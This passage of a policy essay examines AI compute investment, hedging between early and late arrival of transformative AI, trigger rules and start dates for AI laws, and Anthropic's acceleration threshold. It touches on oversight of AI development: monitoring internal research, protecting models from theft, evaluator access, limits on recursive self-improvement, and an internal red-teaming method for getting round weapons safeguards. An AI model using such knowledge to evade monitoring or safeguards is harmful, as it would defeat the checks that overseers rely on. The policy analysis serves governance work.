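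Compute also affects who has the best model. When Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion. Amodei agreed that there was some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first. He had the impression that some rivals had "not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking.

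He also expects the few leading companies to keep healthy margins, as in a Cournot equilibrium, where each firm chooses its output and takes its rivals' as given. Such firms still build more capacity, and charge customers less, than they would if they acted together, because each ignores how its own capacity lowers the price its rivals get. In the simplest version, where price falls linearly with output, three firms together produce 1.5 times as much as a single firm would.

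Borrowed money can make overbuilding worse. In the 1.5-times example, an order of ten units loses 1.5 on average, but it makes 5 if demand grows tenfold. Owners who could leave all the losses to lenders would count only the gain, which averages 1.67, and prefer that to a guaranteed profit of 1. Lenders can prevent this by charging more or requiring owners to put in some of their own money.

### The investors' disagreement

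Investors who think companies are building too little can point to Anthropic's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that ratio, the newsvendor rule sets capacity at the 52nd percentile of forecast demand, and counting the value of spare chips for research would raise that percentile further. They can also point to Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and says the company can fund its plan, although spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient. Patel thinks that if AI matched a country of geniuses, even $5 trillion of compute would be worth buying.

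People who think companies are building too much point to their finances. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and the big four's combined free cash flow over 12 months fell 70%, to $62 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion from share sales in that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). But The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that investors worry both that companies will overspend and that they will spend too little and fall behind.

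In Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors suggests that the market may be leaving a period of "investment in compute at any cost". He still expects Anthropic to do well, so an investor can be skeptical of the companies that build data centers and still have confidence in the companies that rent them.

Anthropic earned the $2.08 during a shortage, so it supports building more capacity less strongly than it seems to. Extra capacity may have to serve less valuable uses at lower prices, and the company warns that margins may shrink as hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. The price of renting existing chips would be a more direct sign of whether companies have built enough. If that price keeps rising as the data centers now under construction open, they have probably built too little. If it falls much faster than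 the usual 30% a year, they have probably built too much, unless new chips have improved unusually quickly.

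## Designing public policy for several possible trends

A government has more options than the builder of a data center, who has to stake everything on one order. It can spread its effort over several outcomes, write a start date into law, or promise to act once a measurement reaches a stated level. Suppose again that the regulator wants outside testers at work before AI systems reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours. In the illustration, they reach it in month 19 if progress accelerates, in month 24 if it stays steady, and never if it flattens.

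### Hedging against early arrival

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics give the early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. His main reason is that the world would be least prepared for it. He also expects work on AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, so each contribution made now counts for more.

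How much extra weight is right depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that transformative AI arrives early, and $\lambda$ the value of preparation in that case relative to its value if AI arrives late. If each doubling of the money spent on a case adds the same amount of preparation for it, the best share of the budget for early arrival is

$$x = \frac{p\lambda}{p\lambda + 1 - p}$$

| Probability of early arrival | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
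|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The first row uses Ord's estimate of a one in five chance within five years. His "somewhat more" would fit a $\lambda$ of about 2. The second row is closer to Ryan Greenblatt's view. He replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines, and he gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research in under five years and a 25% chance that it does so in under two and a half.

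Greenblatt also has reasons to set $\lambda$ high. Plans for the near future are easier to target because less will have changed, he considers early arrival of AI more dangerous, and he thinks people reason better about concrete, nearby events. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the work should go into making the long-run future good, not just avoiding disaster, and that such work may achieve more if AI comes late.

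His expectation that work on short timelines stays useful on long ones may matter more than his probabilities. If such work kept half its value when AI came late, the best share to spend on it, given a 20% chance of early AI and a $\lambda$ of 2, would rise from 33% to 67%. This calculation assumes that work aimed at late arrival is worthless if AI comes early, which understates the value of projects such as training government staff.

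Ord agrees that the world hedges too little, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have stopped hedging and started betting on early arrival. Some of the most valuable projects grow slowly. When Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

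He illustrates the danger of planning for a single date with Daniel Kokotajlo's published forecast, which implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after that. By that forecast, anyone who prepared only for the most likely period would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

After METR's November report, Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI system that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If early arrival has a probability of 50% and $\lambda$ is 2, preparing for it should get two thirds of the budget. The remaining third is still a lot of money, and a successful slowdown would make slower projects more valuable. The case for planning mainly for 2027 also depends on the speed-up at Anthropic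 continuing, and the public data cannot yet show whether it was a single jump.

### Measures that suit every case and measures that bet on one

Incident reporting is useful under all three trends. If progress flattens, companies will still put existing systems to new uses, and reports will show which of those uses need rules. If progress accelerates, the reports will be less helpful, since they arrive after the harm and the next system may fail differently. Measurement is also useful in all three cases, and if progress flattens, the regulator can use it to decide when to stop spending.

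Protecting models from theft is also worthwhile whichever curve is right. If progress flattened, a stolen model would stay close to the frontier for years. If progress accelerated, newer models would soon overtake it, but in the meantime the thief could use it to help build a successor. AI developers' systems already have security weaknesses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

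Export controls on chips make the most sense if advanced AI arrives soon. They deny a rival computing power now, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord warns that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. A large retraining program for office workers makes the most sense if AI displaces them quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can wait for observed effects such as job losses, but waiting would be dangerous for security, where they want governments to act on what AI systems can do before any damage appears in statistics.

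Some rules written for one possible trend would do little harm under the others. Mathur reports that Amodei has called for a law limiting recursive self-improvement. If AI systems never became able to build their successors, this law would restrict almost nothing. A general pause in development, however, would deprive people of the benefits of new systems even if progress was about to flatten by itself.

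### Start dates as forecasts

When drafters give a law a fixed start date, they implicitly forecast that the rule will not come too late for the AI systems of that time and will still make sense for them. The table shows how much the three curves differ on the start dates of several laws, if month 0 of the illustration is the beginning of November 2026. The January start date for Illinois is an assumption.

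| Start | Rule | Flattening (hours) | Steady (hours) | Accelerating (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| December 2027 | First EU duties for high-risk AI | 120 | 150 | 210 |
| January 2028 | Audits in Illinois | 140 | 180 | 270 |
| August 2028 | Remaining EU duties for high-risk AI | 280 | 610 | 2,100 |

New York's law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That is so soon that the choice of curve makes no difference to the start date. But the law identifies the models it covers partly by the compute used to train them, which relies on a forecast of how much compute a dangerous model will need. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, a model trained in 2029 will perform like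 one trained in 2027 with 12 times the compute. If better algorithms accelerate progress, dangerous models could fall below the compute threshold. If progress flattens, the threshold will continue to cover roughly the models the drafters intended.

Outside audits need more preparation, so starting them in 2028 gives auditors time to hire and train people. If progress has stalled by then, auditors will examine systems much like those of the year before, and this routine work may be more expensive than it is worth. If progress has accelerated, the systems that most needed an audit may already have been in use for months, and methods designed in 2026 may not suit them.

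The European Union has already postponed parts of its AI Act. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were originally due in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products were due a year later. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first delay is 16 months, long enough for the time horizon to double four times in the steady case.

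Some high-risk uses of AI do not become more dangerous as the horizon lengthens. An unfair hiring tool does harm in proportion to the number of employers who use it, and that number can grow even if AI stops improving. The EU's duties would therefore still be needed if progress flattened, and the delay would still allow harm. If progress accelerates, the harder problem will be making the duties fit the way employers use AI, because by 2028 they may be using general AI agents to run much of the hiring process, with no separate hiring tool to document and test.

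In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the duties start once technical standards and other support were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The law as passed has the fixed dates. Companies can plan around a date, but a start tied to standards would have depended on how fast the standards committees worked, which is unrelated to how fast AI advances.

For the regulator that needs testers before AI systems reach 1,000 hours, a start date of August 2028 would be two months late if progress accelerated and three months early if it stayed steady. If progress flattened, the testers would be preparing for systems that never came. Starting three months earlier would have the testers ready in time if progress accelerated, but would add three months of spending if it stayed steady or flattened.

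### Choosing a trigger

With a trigger rule, the regulator decides in advance what it will measure, what result will make it act and what it will then do. It has to set the threshold low enough that the action takes effect in time. If the measure must be ready by $T_{\text{need}}$ and has a lead time $L$, the threshold should be no higher than

$$h^{*} = h(T_{\text{need}} - L)$$

where $h$ is the fastest curve that the regulator wants to guard against. The table takes the accelerating curve, with a deadline in month 19. It includes the testers and the secure laboratory from the earlier example, and adds an inspection unit that takes a year to set up. The last three columns show when the horizon reaches each threshold, if the regulator can measure it perfectly.

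| Measure | Lead time | Threshold | Accelerating | Steady | Flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure laboratory | 18 months | 18 hours | Month 1 | Month 1 | Month 1 |
| Inspection unit | 12 months | 53 hours | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 7 |
| Outside testers | 3 months | 420 hours | Month 16 | Month 19 | Month 29 |

For the laboratory and the inspection unit, the trigger is no better than a fixed date. A threshold low enough to leave a year for the work lies on the part of the record where the curves are still nearly the same, so the horizon reaches it at almost the same time whichever curve is right. A trigger is much more useful for the testers. They would arrive just in time if progress accelerated and two months early if it stayed steady. If progress flattened, they would still be unnecessary, but the regulator would start paying for them 13 months later than if it accelerated.

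Measurement error makes the choice harder. If the true horizon is exactly 420 hours, an unbiased measurement has an even chance of coming out too low, in which case the regulator would not act. With METR's usual error, the threshold would have to drop to about 230 hours for a single measurement to have a 90% chance of triggering action in time. But the flattening curve reaches 230 hours in month 19, ten months before it reaches 420. Halving the error would allow a threshold of about 310 hours, which the flattening curve reaches in month 22.

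By moving the threshold, the regulator can reduce missed alarms or false alarms, but only at the expense of more of the other. Reducing both requires a better measurement. Given the costs in the preparation table, the regulator should accept more false alarms than missed ones unless it thinks acceleration is much less likely than flattening.

Testing also has to be frequent. If AI followed the accelerating curve, annual tests would measure 167 hours in month 12 and 6,600 hours in month 24, and the testers would arrive in month 27, eight months late. Quarterly tests would reduce the delay to two months, and monthly tests would remove it. Sarma and colleagues also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time. But more frequent tests bring more false alarms. If each quarterly test had a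 10% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 34%.

A company that faces new duties above a certain score has a reason to stay just below it or delay the test. The expert draft for California, quoted in Transformer, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy". Policymakers can reduce the incentive to avoid them by letting any of several measurements trigger the duties, so that a company gains little by keeping just one low.

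Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines: AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. One doubling would take METR's estimate from about one work week to two, so the first trigger could be met by spring 2027 at recent rates. Planners would only reassess their assumptions in response, so a false alarm would do little harm, but an agency with no plan ready would lose months deciding what to do.

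### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The best test so far of a trigger rule in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if safeguards fell behind. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

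The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

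Including what the company expects is good design, because security takes a long time to build and an observed doubling would come too late to start. It also means that a judgment about future models can decide the matter. Within two weeks in November 2026, well-informed people described the company's position in several ways:

| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2 | Anthropic's stock market filing | It may soon meet the threshold |
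| November 6 | Cotra | It appears to have crossed it already |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has probably not met it |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | It has met it, judging by expected models and the overall pace |

If the error in METR's estimate of 1.9 follows a bell curve on a log scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A rule that depends on such a narrow margin will cause disputes even among honest people.

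The wording leaves more room for them. If AI had already sped up research by 10% during the period METR used as its baseline, a measured factor of 1.9 would mean a true factor of about 2.1. But METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and someone who counted only that part would get a factor of about 1.7 and could say that AI had not doubled the pace. Cotra's summary requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling, so it does not support that reading, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could argue for it.

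Missed alarms seem to have been the larger problem in practice. If the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, as METR thought plausible, the company's declaration came almost four months later, long enough for the time horizon to double once in the steady case. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had not always recognized significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

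### Who measures and who can redact

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold, and outsiders have found fault with its evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR criticized the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic had partly relied. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR later used private data to review the August report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

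Under the terms of that work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its own findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which is better than leaving information out without saying so.

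METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models and free use of them in its research, as KSL notes. A law could remove this dependence by giving evaluators a right of entry. Amodei himself has proposed a law that would place evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and let regulators block the training or use of models whose risks they judged unacceptable.

Confidential access would also help with the redactions. Anthropic's concern about helping other developers go faster is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator that is bound to secrecy and can compare several companies.

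Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has met its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for such workarounds. In October, almost three months early, Anthropic reported success after its own comparison of the two. The archive also includes goals that the company has "meaningfully modified", so a company can change a deadline it set for itself as easily as a threshold.

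### Whether a commitment survives competition

The February change made Anthropic's promise depend on a second measurement, its lead over competitors. That lead is probably harder to measure than Anthropic's own rate of progress, because rivals also have unreleased models. A company that underestimates its lead will keep going when its policy requires it to stop. The promise is also weakest when several companies are closely matched, which is when each has the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

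Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down once since then, delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The delay gave competitors time to gain ground, since leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur's account of Amodei's post. At one doubling every four months, the time horizon grows by about a quarter in six weeks. Amodei described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard, so it shows that the company was willing to let competitors gain ground, but not that a threshold forced it to.

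A longer pause would be much more expensive for a company acting alone. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require slowing progress, especially when AI itself is driving that progress. Those investors have been warned, but they can still push the company to move faster if a rival takes its customers.

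Sarma and colleagues describe monitoring automated research as a collective action problem, because a company that reports its own acceleration invites regulation and bad publicity while silent competitors avoid both. They suggest shared voluntary standards or agreements arranged by government. A legal duty on all developers would be stronger than either for enforcing a pause. It would spread the burden among developers within one country, but a foreign competitor could still gain from the pause.

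A law could set a public trigger rule that specifies the measurement and the baseline and requires quarterly reports from an evaluator with a right of access. A reading within the margin of error of the threshold would trigger modest measures, such as tighter security and more frequent tests. A developer would have to stop a training run only if a reading clearly crossed the threshold or several indicators agreed. The law should also specify what happens if a company refuses the test. Otherwise, a developer close to the threshold could avoid the consequences by withholding the data.

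### Scenarios from official and research bodies

Official bodies now present several possible futures and mostly decline to choose among them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), uses four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats a slowdown and a halt as separate scenarios, which the three cases here do not.

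These ranges are useful to a minister who has heard only one forecast, but less useful for setting a budget, because a list of plausible scenarios without probabilities can justify almost any level of spending. The safety report makes no policy recommendations, including on how policy should differ between scenarios.

Sarma and colleagues go further in their review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI without first agreeing how likely it is, just as defense planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan. They add that plans for the harder scenarios often produce tools that also help in the easier ones.

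For every scenario, the review recommends that governments pay for independent testing, fund a wider range of forecasting methods and have outsiders check the most influential models. Other recommendations, such as the triggers for reassessment, depend on events. In the fastest scenario, AGI arrives within one to four years. The review accepts that governments would then have to compress much of this preparation radically, and that events might overtake it entirely. It concludes that governments should hurry, but its summary does not say which items to drop if there is time for only a few.

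Slow projects such as the secure laboratory have to start now, because they would be finished too late if they waited for a trigger. Measures that take a few weeks or months, such as hiring testers or requiring more frequent reports, can wait for a trigger if the legal powers and money are already in place. Passing the law that grants those powers may take longer than carrying out any measure it authorizes, so a government that plans to rely on triggers has to legislate well before the first one is met.
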